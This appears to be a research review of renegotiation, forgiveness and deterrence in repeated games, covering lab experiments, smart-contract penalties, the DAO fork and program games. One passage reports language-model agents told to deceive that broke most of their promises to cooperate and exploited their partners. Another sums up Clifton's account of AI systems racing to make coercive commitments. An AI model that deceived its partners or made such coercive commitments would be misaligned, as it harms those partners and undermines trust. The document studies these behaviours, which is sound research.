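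A small cost of renegotiation has a similarly large effect. *Costly renegotiation in repeated Bertand games* (2010) shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain any collusive profit if renegotiating costs them anything at all.

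## Do people forgive when they can talk after a deviation?

Farrell and Maskin's argument predicts that players who can talk after a deviation will often forgive it, and that this will encourage cheating. The students in Helland and Hovi's experiment could not talk, so it did not test this prediction. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, let some students chat after one had cheated the other. The students often forgave, as the theory predicts, but they also cooperated more than students who had no chance to forgive.

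### A price game with two periods

In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, students played in pairs as sellers. In each of two periods, both sellers chose a low, medium or high price at the same time, and they saw the first-period prices before choosing again. Payoffs were in experimental units, with 130 units worth a dollar. Each cell below gives a player's payoff in the first period and then in the second.

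| Own price | Other chooses Low | Other chooses Medium | Other chooses High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 15 / 30 | 54 / 56 | 54 / 56 |
| **Medium** | −24 / 4 | 45 / 90 | 114 / 96 |
| **High** | −24 / 4 | −24 / 4 | 60 / 120 |

The first period on its own has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose Low. The second period represents the rest of a longer relationship. In that period, it is an equilibrium for both to choose Low, for both to choose Medium or for both to choose High, so the players can use a bad equilibrium as a threat.

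Two players who choose High throughout get 60 + 120 = 180 each. The best way to cheat is to choose Medium in the first period, which brings 114 instead of 60. If both players then choose Low, the cheater ends up with 144, so the punishment deters cheating. If both then choose Medium, the cheater ends up with 204, so this milder punishment does not deter cheating.

If both players choose Low in the second period, the victim and the cheater each earn 90 units less than if both choose High. If they can talk before that period, both will want High whatever happened in the first, and the cheater will get 234. Players who foresee this have no punishment to deter them from cheating, so the prediction is that both choose Low in the first period. Cooper and Kühn picked these payoffs to make the prediction as stark as possible. No second-period equilibrium hurts the cheater while rewarding the victim,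 so the players have no penance-like punishment to use instead.

A player gains 54 by cheating and loses 90 if punished. By the author's calculation, cheating is therefore profitable when the players forgive more than 40% of the time.

### Five kinds of communication

The participants were 346 students at Case Western Reserve University. They played 20 rounds, each a two-period game against a new, randomly chosen partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86% of students chose Low in the first period and 4% chose High. Cooper and Kühn then introduced different kinds of communication for different groups.

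| Communication from round 11 | Students | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Almost none |
| Suggested prices for the first period | 68 | Rose, then almost disappeared |
| The same, plus suggested second-period prices depending on the first | 74 | Rose, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | 64 | Fell after a strong start, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each period | 76 | Stayed high throughout, the highest of the five |

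The middle row is puzzling because those students could threaten to choose Low in response to cheating, which would deter it if believed. But they rarely did so, and about 90% of their explicit threats were to choose Medium, which leaves cheating profitable. Students who received a threat cheated about as often as those who received none.

With free chat before the first period, every explicit threat was to play Low. Receiving one lowered a student's chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. Students who had received such a threat, sent one, or promised to behave lost about 28 units on average by cheating, while everyone else gained about 24. As students learned to make these threats, high prices recovered. So the ordinary theory of punishment fit the results rather well when nobody could talk after the first period.

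Cooper and Kühn expected a second chat to undo this, but high prices were more common with it than in any other group. The difference from the single-chat group was statistically significant, but each treatment had only three sessions, and students within a session kept meeting one another, so their choices were not fully independent. Two of the three sessions with a second chat also ran out of time, after 16 and 18 rounds, just as the single-chat group was recovering, so a longer experiment might have found a smaller gap.

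### Forgiveness with a scolding

The students did renegotiate. In 89% of the dialogues after one student had cheated and the other had not, somebody proposed that both choose High, and 64% of those pairs did. Where nobody proposed it, only 14% did. The 14% comes from about seven cases, and students too angry to propose High may also have been less willing to choose it. But the comparison between the two chat groups also suggests that talking helped. Among students whose partner had cheated, 65% still chose High in the second period if they could talk first, against 45% if they couldn't. In the last five rounds, the figures were 75% and 39%.

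Overall, about 58% of pairs returned to High after one-sided cheating, well above the 40% limit beyond which cheating is profitable despite the threat of punishment. Even if all the other pairs had punished by choosing Low, a cheater would have averaged about 196 units, compared with 180 for each player when neither cheated. Cooper and Kühn themselves found that cheating raised a student's total by an average of 10 units in the first two rounds of chat and by 35 in the fifth and sixth, yet the rate of cheating stayed low.

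They explain this by what else the students said. About half of the dialogues after cheating contained an apology, and nearly as many contained an excuse. In about a quarter, somebody pointed out that both would gain from High, which is the argument Farrell and Maskin expect. But 73% of the students who had been cheated also told the cheater off, often crudely (one wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas").

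Cooper and Kühn think that this scolding replaced the lost money as the punishment for cheating. A victim can insult a cheater without losing money and still agree to choose High, so the victim has no reason to cancel this punishment. In this respect it resembles penance. The scolding also didn't have to hurt much. When cheating paid 35 units, a student would do better to stay honest if avoiding a scolding was worth more than 27 cents to them.

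Some indirect evidence supports this. Students who expected a second chat hardly ever threatened to choose Low. In that group, vague threats, which named no price, lowered the partner's chance of cheating by about 25 percentage points. They had no clear effect in the group with a single chat. Vague threats may have worked by reminding people that they would have to face their partner afterwards. But such threats appeared in only about 20 of roughly 300 dialogues, so the estimate is fragile.

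The students who were scolded are the weak point in this account. Cooper and Kühn call the 20 students who were ever scolded "cheaters" and the other 56 "noncheaters". The cheaters broke 49% of their agreements overall and 52% of those they made after a scolding, so the scoldings did not reform them. The noncheaters broke only 2%, partly because a student who cheated often would almost certainly have been scolded at some point and so counted as a cheater.

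Cooper and Kühn call it an educated guess that noncheaters feared being scolded. The guess rests partly on the fact that noncheaters scolded others in 80% of the cases in which a partner cheated them. They may instead have disliked having to explain themselves. Either way, the arrangement depended on cheaters being a minority, because a group with many more of them would have forgiven often and had little to deter cheating.

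Scolding also didn't always replace financial punishment. Of the victims who scolded, 42% then chose a price below High, compared with 22% of those who didn't scold. The angriest students seem to have both scolded and punished financially.

### Why a similar experiment found the opposite

In *Credible communication and cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2012) also used a two-stage game, in which players could sustain cooperation in the first stage by threatening punishment in the second. Some participants could send messages only before play, while others could also send them between the stages. Messages before play raised cooperation when players could not talk again later, but this effect was significantly smaller when they could.

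*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2011), an earlier working paper on the experiment, reports a stronger result: messages before play had a significant effect only when no later talk was possible. The published wording is more informative, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups differ little. *Bargaining and Communication in Games* (Andersson, 2008) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that first-stage cooperation was lower when participants could talk between the stages. This is what renegotiation theory predicts and the opposite of what Cooper and Kühn found.

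The most likely reason is that Andersson and Wengström's participants chose from a limited set of messages. They could propose what to do next but could not criticize a cheater, so renegotiation removed one punishment without adding another.

Cooper and Kühn checked this with a follow-up in their own game. They took the treatment with suggested prices for both periods and let students suggest another price after seeing the first period's outcome. This had little effect on high prices. The game and the student population were the same as before, so the lack of free conversation plausibly explains why the second round of messages no longer helped.

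But the follow-up didn't reproduce Andersson and Wengström's decline either. High prices had almost collapsed under limited messages even without renegotiation, so there may have been little room for a further decline. The evidence that later talk is harmful therefore still comes mainly from one experiment, and other differences between the two games could partly explain the disagreement.

The number of messages seems to matter less than their kind. Cooper and Kühn (2016), in *Communication and Cooperation*, gave students more rounds of limited messages, which made it easier to reach an agreement but did not increase cooperation. They conclude that limited messages are a poor substitute for chat. Limited messages do give a cleaner test of renegotiation theory, in which talk serves only to choose the next plan, but free chat is closer to how people who have just been cheated would behave.

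Andersson's thesis also reports an experiment in which pairs of sellers played a repeated price game with messages that were free, cheap or expensive. When messages cost something, the sellers sent fewer of them, charged higher prices and kept to their agreements for longer. The economist Barbara McCutcheon had used the theoretical result at the end of the last section, that a small cost of renegotiating protects collusion, to argue that laws against discussing prices might help cartels by discouraging firms from meeting again to call off a price war. Andersson found the higher prices she predicted but no support for her explanation, so something other than less renegotiation may have been responsible.

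### Penalties written by people who expect to renegotiate

Contracts often specify what a party must pay for backing out. If the parties can change the contract later, they may set a different penalty at the start. Landeo and Spier tested this in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (2015) with a seller, a buyer, and a rival who can make the product more cheaply.

Suppose the buyer signs a contract to buy from the seller at 1,300, which is the seller's cost, or pay a penalty of 1,000 for buying elsewhere. To win the buyer, a rival can charge no more than 300. In Landeo and Spier's game the nearest available price is 200, and a rival whose cost is 100 would accept it. The rival then earns 100, and the seller collects 1,000 without producing anything. Although the penalty formally threatens the buyer, its purpose is to take profit from the rival by forcing down the rival's price.

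Now suppose that the seller and the buyer can revise the contract after hearing the rival's price, and that the rival asks for 1,100. With the original penalty, switching would cost the buyer 2,100, so the buyer would stay and the seller would make no profit. If the seller cuts the penalty to 100, the buyer switches and saves 100, and the seller collects 100, so both prefer the smaller penalty. A rival who foresees this has no reason to charge only 200.

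The participants partly followed this logic. When renegotiation was possible, sellers proposed the lowest penalty more often and rivals asked for the highest price more often. So the prospect of forgiveness can weaken a threat before anybody breaks an agreement, because people stop writing down penalties they don't expect to enforce.

Other behaviour didn't fit the theory. Even when nobody could change the contract, most sellers asked for less than the 1,000 that theory recommends. When renegotiation was possible, sellers still captured some of the rival's profit. Landeo and Spier suggest that a moderate penalty led the buyer to expect a fair division. A rival who then charged too much risked offending the buyer, who might refuse to switch. Rivals charged less to avoid this, so the seller had no need to cut the penalty.

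Two further treatments fit this explanation. When the seller could dictate the division, the seller chose the highest penalty, so the earlier restraint seems to have come from anticipating others' reactions, not from generosity. When the buyer and the rival could chat, the players divided the gains more evenly. As with Cooper and Kühn's scoldings, the outcome depended partly on how people reacted to unfair treatment, which a calculation based only on money leaves out.

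*It Takes Three to Tango* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), an earlier version of the study with Yale students as participants, suggests that the findings may also apply to golden parachutes, the payouts promised to managers who lose their jobs in a takeover. A board that expects to negotiate such a payout down when a bidder appears will get less protection from it.

### Language models after a deviation

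Some companies now use language models as agents that negotiate and trade with one another, so it matters whether such agents forgive. Early evidence suggested that they didn't. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player had defected just once. But GPT-4 is much older than today's models, and it couldn't talk to the other player to make peace.

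In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, play a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, with a 10% chance that any choice would be reversed. In some games, the agents could message each other every round. Agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation after both had defected 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. These agents also cooperated more overall when they could talk.

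So forgiveness and cooperation rose together, as they did when Cooper and Kühn gave students a second chat. But these agents could talk in every round, including before anyone had defected. Messages could have increased cooperation by helping the agents coordinate, even if the prospect of forgiveness made defection more tempting. Separating the two effects would require a comparison like Cooper and Kühn's, in which both groups can talk beforehand and only one can talk afterwards.

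Talk was much less helpful when an agent had instructions to deceive. An offer to make peace is worth accepting only if the other side will keep to it, and these agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for the payoff-maximising agents. In the two-player game, partners eventually stopped trusting the deceivers, and both sides ended up defecting. In a four-player game with a shared resource, the victims had no way to withdraw cooperation from the deceiver alone. One deceiver playing with three well-meaning agents earned an average of 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each.

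In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave agents a separate stage to talk after a deviation. They tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each paired with a copy of itself. Each agent read that a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just ended in a certain way, such as with one side defecting. It then decided whether to apologise, using at most 30 words. In one experiment, an apologising agent could also offer to compensate the other by taking over part of its penalty. After seeing each other's decisions, both agents chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

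Apologies alone did not reliably predict what an agent would do. Claude apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. After one side had defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not for Claude or Mistral.

Compensation could also make forgiveness compatible with deterrence. In the standard version of Ufeoshi and colleagues' game, each agent receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate, while a lone defector receives none and the victim receives 10. If cooperation resumes either way, a defector who pays more than 2 in compensation is worse off than one who never defected (this report's calculation). In the version with harsher penalties, where each agent receives a penalty of 5 for mutual cooperation, the payment would have to exceed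 5. A smaller payment might restore cooperation but leave defection profitable.

This experiment can't show whether the models would defect more often if they expected forgiveness. Ufeoshi and colleagues assigned the defection, so no model had to decide whether to commit one. Each test also ended after the next choice, and the payments changed only the figures that the agents read before making that choice. The agents could send only apologies, so a victim could not scold the defector. If Cooper and Kühn are right about their students, the experiment left out the part of the conversation that deterred people from defecting, although nobody has established that scolding deters language models.

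*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer to Landeo and Spier's setting, with agents that act for a buyer and a seller and can revise a contract. But the agents play only once, and they renegotiate through a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, without free conversation. This design excludes the lasting relationships that make punishment effective and the kind of talk in which Cooper and Kühn's students combined anger with forgiveness.

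### What small stakes leave open

In Cooper and Kühn's game, cheating on an honest partner brought an immediate gain of about 42 cents. Forgiving the cheater instead of moving to Low was worth about 69 cents to each side. A few harsh words can plausibly outweigh sums this small. If the stakes were 100,000 times larger, cheating would bring about $42,000 and forgiving about $69,000, but the harsh words that held cheating in check would hardly hurt 100,000 times as much, and might hurt about the same as before.

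Larger losses could also make victims angrier and less willing to forgive, which would strengthen the original threat. The laboratory results don't show which effect would be stronger. They also don't show how people behave when punishment would ruin both sides, because even the harshest credible punishment in the price game left each student with 30 units, or 23 cents.

Forgiveness is unusually safe in the two-period game because the victim has only one more choice to make with the same partner, and once both expect High, neither gains by choosing anything else. In a lasting relationship, a player who forgives has to consider that the other may cheat again. That might make people more cautious about forgiving than the students were, or the longer relationship might give them more to lose by refusing to forgive.

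Cooper and Kühn hesitate to apply their result to firms. Companies select and promote particular kinds of people, so the mix of honest players and habitual cheaters may differ from that in the experiment. Managers may feel no anger about a broken price agreement because they regard it as part of business, much as poker players regard a bluff. They also usually decide in groups and answer to colleagues, whose opinion may matter more to them than a competitor's insult. Where scolding has little effect, whether people cheat depends on the financial incentives, which favoured cheating in the group with a second chat.

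## Can unchangeable code make the threat hold?

If neither side can cancel a punishment, the forgiveness rate r is zero and the effective probability of punishment equals the announced one. In the running prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, a 5.6% chance of permanent breakdown would then be enough to deter deviation. Locked code seems to make this possible. Each player delegates its choices to a program that cooperates until the other side defects, then randomly decides whether to defect forever. The players can't change the result, even if both regret it.

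Unchangeable code can make the threat hold only if the other player knows about the program before acting, the program controls the punishment, and the players have no way to undo the result together. In any one dispute, only the punisher's program must be unchangeable, because a deviator who faces permanent defection can't restore cooperation alone. But either player might deviate, so both programs must be unchangeable.

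### A lock that the other side can't see

Doubt about whether a lock is genuine weakens a threat in the same way as forgiveness. If the two sides are sure to forgive whenever the lock is fake, a would-be deviator can treat the estimated chance that it is fake as the forgiveness rate. Someone who can't prove that a lock is genuine can compensate by announcing a higher probability of punishment, but this increases their risk if the threat fails.

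Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Schelling with the idea that a player can commit by delegating a decision to an agent with irreversible instructions. Whether this works depends on who can change the instructions and who can see them.

In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. The firm and the workers can rewrite the contract once the rival enters. If they have the same information, they will drop any term that hurts them jointly, so the contract doesn't deter the rival. If one of them has private information, the contract can sometimes keep output high enough to hurt them both, because they can't always agree on a cut when one could gain by misrepresenting what it knows.

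The rival is not part of the deal that ruins this threat. A lock must therefore stop the punisher from changing the program either with the help of whoever runs it or by agreement with the deviator.

Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract the rival can't see leaves the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged under certain conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent, and the agent must share the employer's preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold. When they don't, terms that an employer includes only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent.

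Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, illustrate both problems with a bargaining game. A proposer makes a generous or a stingy offer, and a responder accepts or refuses it. The responder gets 3 by accepting the generous offer, 1 by accepting the stingy one and 0 by refusing the stingy one. Without a contract, the responder would accept a stingy offer, so the proposer makes one.

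Now suppose that the responder first signs a contract with a neutral third party, under which accepting a stingy offer costs the responder an extra payment of more than 1. What happens depends on who can see the contract and who can change it:

- If the proposer can see the contract and nobody can change it, the proposer makes the generous offer.
- If the proposer can't see it but knows that nobody can change it, either offer can occur in equilibrium, depending on what the proposer expects.
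- If the responder and the third party can change it after a stingy offer that both can see, the threat fails. Refusing would waste the 1 that they could share, so they cancel the extra payment and the responder accepts.

The threat can survive renegotiation if the third party never sees the offer. The contract can then give the responder a rebate of 1 for refusing, so the responder is willing to refuse a stingy offer. If the responder asks for new terms, the third party suspects that the offer was generous and that the responder just wants to pay less, so it says no and the old terms stay in force. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give a game in which this doesn't work.

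A player who wants to rely on a delegated threat therefore needs the rival to see the contract and to know that nobody will secretly rewrite it. Publishing a program's code isn't enough, because the rival also has to know that the published version will run and won't be replaced.

### What the code can control

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but a program that outputs "cooperate" proves little unless that output makes the robot press the matching button. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap" and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, might help to close it.

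The gap is wider when the punishment depends on people. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) gives the example of a lawn-mowing contract with a sensor that measures the grass. The program can control the payment but can't make anybody mow.

Permanent breakdown is hard to enforce for a similar reason. A program can be written never to cooperate, but it can't stop its owner from cooperating in some other way. Two firms whose locked programs are stuck in a price war could start selling through new companies with new programs, and both would gain by doing so.

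Money is easier to control. Suppose each player leaves a deposit with the program, which destroys a deviator's deposit one period after the deviation. In the running example, a deposit of about 1.11 is enough if its destruction is certain. If the program destroys it with a probability of only 5.6%, the deposit has to be 20, which is also the value of receiving 2 per period for ever at δ = 0.9. Destroying the deposit can therefore deter deviation as well as permanent breakdown does, and cooperation can continue afterwards. The lock also has to hold only until the deposit is destroyed, rather than for ever as it would with permanent breakdown.

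### Why ordinary penalty clauses don't bind

Contracts have long included penalties, but ordinary penalties often fail to solve the hold-up problem described earlier. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) explains why.

The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 a season plus two cents per salmon. Once in Alaska, the men refused to fish unless the $50 became $100, and the association agreed. A lower court upheld the new terms, but an American appeals court rejected them in 1902. Holden and Malani think courts will often make mistakes in such cases, because it is hard to prove whether a new deal reflects changed circumstances or pressure.

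The parties could agree in advance on a large penalty for demanding new terms, but they often have a reason to renegotiate it when it falls due. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts don't usually interfere when both parties agree to replace a contract. According to Holden and Malani, American courts don't allow the parties to rule out future changes. Courts are also reluctant to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss, although such penalties deter best.

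It also matters who receives the money. A penalty paid to the injured party can protect that party so well that it invests too much. Paying an outsider avoids this, but then both parties would rather split the money between themselves.

Holden and Malani imagine a machine that holds a party's cash and burns it if that party breaks its commitment. The machine also burns the cash if anyone, including a court, tries to switch it off. They argue that a smart contract on a blockchain can do much the same. A smart contract is a program that carries out transactions automatically. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, which makes past entries very hard to change.

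In their example, a contract between Apple and the glass maker Corning has Apple make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and Corning can respond by demanding a default trade at terms fixed in advance. This protects investment only if Apple's offer is final. If Corning refuses it, both companies may want Apple to make another offer.

To prevent this, Apple keeps enough money to cover the penalty in an account that the smart contract controls. If Apple makes a second offer or refuses the default trade, the smart contract sends the penalty to randomly generated accounts and publishes their keys, so anyone can take the money. Neither company knows who will get it, so they have nobody to ask for it back. If a court orders Corning to compensate Apple, the smart contract can raise the penalty by the same amount, leaving Apple no better off.

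This design directly addresses the problem of forgiveness. Both companies can want to cancel the penalty and still be unable to do so.

### Deals outside the code

Apple and Corning could still try to renegotiate without triggering the penalty. Suppose the contract price is 100, but Apple could push it down to 80 if there were no penalty. The companies could trade at 100 and then take 20 off the price of their next order. The program would process each transaction as normal, but together they would in effect give Apple a price of 80 on the first order.

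Holden and Malani suggest letting the program monitor the companies' messages and bank accounts as well as the blockchain. They accept that it couldn't easily monitor in-person conversations, or accounts at banks that don't allow access. The program could also penalise any second trade between the companies, or only those at a lower price. But the companies may have good reasons to trade again, and a lower price may reflect lower costs, so a program that blocks more side deals will also block more useful deals.

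The players in a repeated game can escape the punishment in a similar way if the program relies on their reports. After a deviation, both would gain by reporting that nothing happened. The program would then leave the deposit alone, without anyone having changed the code.

Someone could also compensate the deviator after the punishment. The other player has little reason to do this, because they would have to use their own money if the program had destroyed the deposit, and would rather keep the deposit if the program had given it to them. But a backer who wanted the deviation might promise in advance to cover the loss. A company that expects its parent to refund the deposit has little reason to fear losing it, even if nobody can change the program.

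### What courts can still do

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* distinguishes between weak smart contracts, which a court can alter fairly easily, and strong ones, which would cost too much to alter or revoke. Courts can't stop a strong contract once it is running.

Holden and Malani think governments are unlikely to ban blockchains altogether, because banks and other businesses find the technology useful. They consider a narrower ban on automatic penalties more plausible but hard to enforce, since both parties want the penalty when they sign and have little reason to report it. They think the biggest legal risk comes from people who were coerced into signing, and they expect courts to intervene mainly when one side had much more bargaining power.

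They also argue that legislators would have little reason to act, because the commitment hurts no outsiders. That may be true of Apple and Corning, but if two firms use locked penalties to sustain a cartel, their customers pay higher prices and have good reason to complain. Holden and Malani had both consulted for a blockchain start-up, though they say this has no bearing on the question.

A court that can't stop a program can still punish the people who set it up. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* describes how the British bookseller Richard Carlile tried to avoid prosecution by selling banned books through a machine. Customers turned a dial to the title they wanted and put in their money, and the book dropped out. Carlile hoped the Crown would be unable to prove who had made the sale, but the courts convicted him and his employee.

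### When the platform reverses the result

Holden and Malani say that nobody can undo a smart contract's transactions without controlling a majority of the network's computing power or tokens. In 2016, miners with a majority of the computing power on Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts, backed such a reversal.

The DAO was a fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Vitalik Buterin (2016), who created Ethereum, reported in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* on 17 June that someone was draining the fund's ether, Ethereum's currency. The attacker had asked to split off part of the fund, then repeated the request before the first had finished, collecting the same money many times. The program's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate fund for about 27 days before the attacker could withdraw it. Buterin described a proposal to freeze the money without reversing any transactions.

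Hacking Distributed (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move the rest of the money, originally worth around $100 million, out of the attacker's reach. On 28 June, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that a flaw in the freeze software could let attackers slow the network by making its computers do unpaid work.

By 15 July, the plan was to move the money back. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. A community vote would set the default choice in Geth, one of the programs for running Ethereum. The plan would let investors reclaim one ether for every 100 DAO tokens.

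The reversal took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the reversal had moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the friendly hackers' funds into a recovery contract, which had already returned about 4.5 million to investors. Roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that add new transactions to the record, had adopted the change.

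Others kept the original record going under the name Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both versions. In September, Fortune (2016) put the total value of Ethereum Classic at $119 million and cited a report that the thief still held about $7 million of it. The theft was therefore reversed only on the version that most people used.

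The DAO's code had carried out a theft, and the majority didn't need the thief's consent to reverse it. A majority that can do this could also cancel a punishment, even if the punisher wants to keep it.

But the circumstances were unusual. Many people had lost money, and critics complained, Fortune reported, that some influential supporters of the reversal had invested in The DAO themselves. Two companies in a private dispute could hardly persuade thousands of strangers to rewrite a shared record. The 27-day delay also gave Ethereum's users time to organise while the money was still in known accounts. Holden and Malani's penalty would be harder to reverse, because it goes to many unknown people who can spend it immediately.

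The risk of a reversal is therefore greatest for large punishments that affect many people and take effect slowly. A reversal has the same effect on deterrence as forgiveness by the players.

### Commitments between AI systems

Clifton's agenda discusses how these problems might change if powerful AI systems negotiated with one another. Such systems might be able to inspect each other's code, modify themselves or build sophisticated commitment devices, which could make their threats more credible. But AI systems lack some of the signals people use to show they mean a threat, such as visible anger. Humans or other AI systems may also understand an AI system too poorly to trust its commitments.

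In the language model experiments described earlier, agents instructed to deceive broke most of their promises, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's word. Reading an agent's code might not be enough either, because a language model can behave differently under new instructions. A lock would have to prevent changes to both the model and its instructions, and stop the owner from switching to another agent.

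Better commitment devices could also make conflict more likely. In one of Clifton's examples, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a commitment, the threatener would rather back down than lose 2, so the target can refuse. If the threatener commits first, the target does better by giving in. But if the target has already committed to refusing and the threatener commits to punishing, neither can back down and both lose.

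Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might similarly race to commit first. Transparency could help if it let each side notice the other's preparations in time. But it could also encourage the race, because throwing out the steering wheel is useful only if the other driver sees it. Clifton leaves open which effect would be stronger, and notes that research on credible commitment could itself make coercive threats more effective.

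If a program is locked so that its owner can't change it to forgive a violation, the owner also can't change it to back down. One possible remedy is to write the conditions for a compromise into the program before locking it, so that it can settle without its owner stepping in.

### What better code can't fix

Some of the obstacles are technical. Engineers may find better ways to prove which program is running and that its output controls what happens. Access to more accounts would make side payments harder to hide, and players with enough money could leave larger deposits.

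Other obstacles would remain even if the code were perfect. The players can start a new relationship that the program doesn't control, and a backer can refund the deviator's losses. Courts can punish the people who set up the program, and the people who run the platform can agree to change its record. If two commitments are incompatible, making them unchangeable doesn't resolve the conflict.

Locked code therefore looks most promising for modest penalties that take effect quickly. If the program destroys a small deposit within minutes, the players have little time to make a deal and the platform has little reason to intervene. Permanent breakdown is much harder to lock in, because as long as it lasts, both players would gain from finding a way around it.

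## Would agents choose to rule out renegotiation?

Even if players could make unbreakable commitments, they would still have to decide what to commit to. They could rule out renegotiation, or they could write it into their programs, which would then replace a harmful outcome with one that both sides prefer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) argues that under mild assumptions players lose nothing by writing it in. The argument suits disputes in which two sides make incompatible demands. It is harder to apply to deterrence, because the prospect of forgiveness can encourage players to deviate.

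### When both programs insist

In a program game, each player submits a program without knowing the other's choice. Each program then reads the other's code and picks an action, so players can make conditional commitments. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting something else.

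Most research on program games looks for Nash equilibria like this one. DiGiovanni and colleagues allow players to be wrong about each other. They assume only that each player submits the program that does best on average given that player's own beliefs about the other, and they call the result a subjective equilibrium.

In their example, two people ask AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

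Suppose the first person expects the second to submit a program that picks slot 2 but switches to slot 1 if the other program always picks it. The first person then does best by submitting a program that always picks slot 1. If the second person reasons the same way about slot 2, the programs pick different slots and both people get 0. Each program can read the other's code, but neither has instructions to respond to it.

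### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which can be anything the player might otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function, which assigns to every outcome a replacement at least as good for both players. It runs as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and stop.
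2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Look up the replacement that each program's function gives for that outcome.
4. If the two replacements match, play this side of the replacement. If they don't, play what the default program would have played against the other default.

In the scheduling example, each agent's default is to insist on its own slot, so step 2 gives no meeting as the outcome. If both functions replace that outcome with slot 3, the people meet and get 1 each.

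Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term safe Pareto improvement (SPI) for a change of strategies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies the players started with. For instance, two countries about to fight over a territory might draw lots for it instead, with each country's chance of getting it equal to its chance of winning the war. In Proposition 1 of their paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues state that it is an SPI for both players to put their defaults into renegotiation programs with the same function, which follows directly from the definitions.

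Proposition 2 addresses whether a player would want to make this change without knowing what the other player will do. A player whose preferred program doesn't renegotiate can make that program the default of a renegotiation program. If the other player's program gives the same replacement, the player does at least as well as before. If not, the new program acts exactly as the old one would have, so the player gets the same payoff as before, provided that the other program treats the new program like the old one.

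For every subjective equilibrium in which some player's program doesn't renegotiate, there is another with the same beliefs in which every player's program does. This shows only that players lose nothing by renegotiating. To conclude that they will renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose to do so when they expect the same payoff either way.

### What the programs can guarantee

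The two replacements have to match exactly, which can bring back the original dispute. The first person might replace a missed meeting with slot 1, and the second with slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both people.

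They then show that players can secure a payoff floor, the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, if the assistants can also draw lots between slots, the efficient outcomes range from payoffs of 3 and 1 to payoffs of 1 and 3, so each person's floor is 1.

By Theorem 3, for any subjective equilibrium that leaves a player below their floor, there is another with the same beliefs in which both players enlarge their sets and get at least their floor. Each player adds the outcomes that give themselves at least their own floor and raise the other only to the other's floor, or leave the other's payoff unchanged if it is already higher. After a missed meeting, the first person would add every outcome that gives the second exactly 1 and the first between 1 and 3. The second person would do the reverse. These additions overlap only where both get 1, which is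 what slot 3 gives them.

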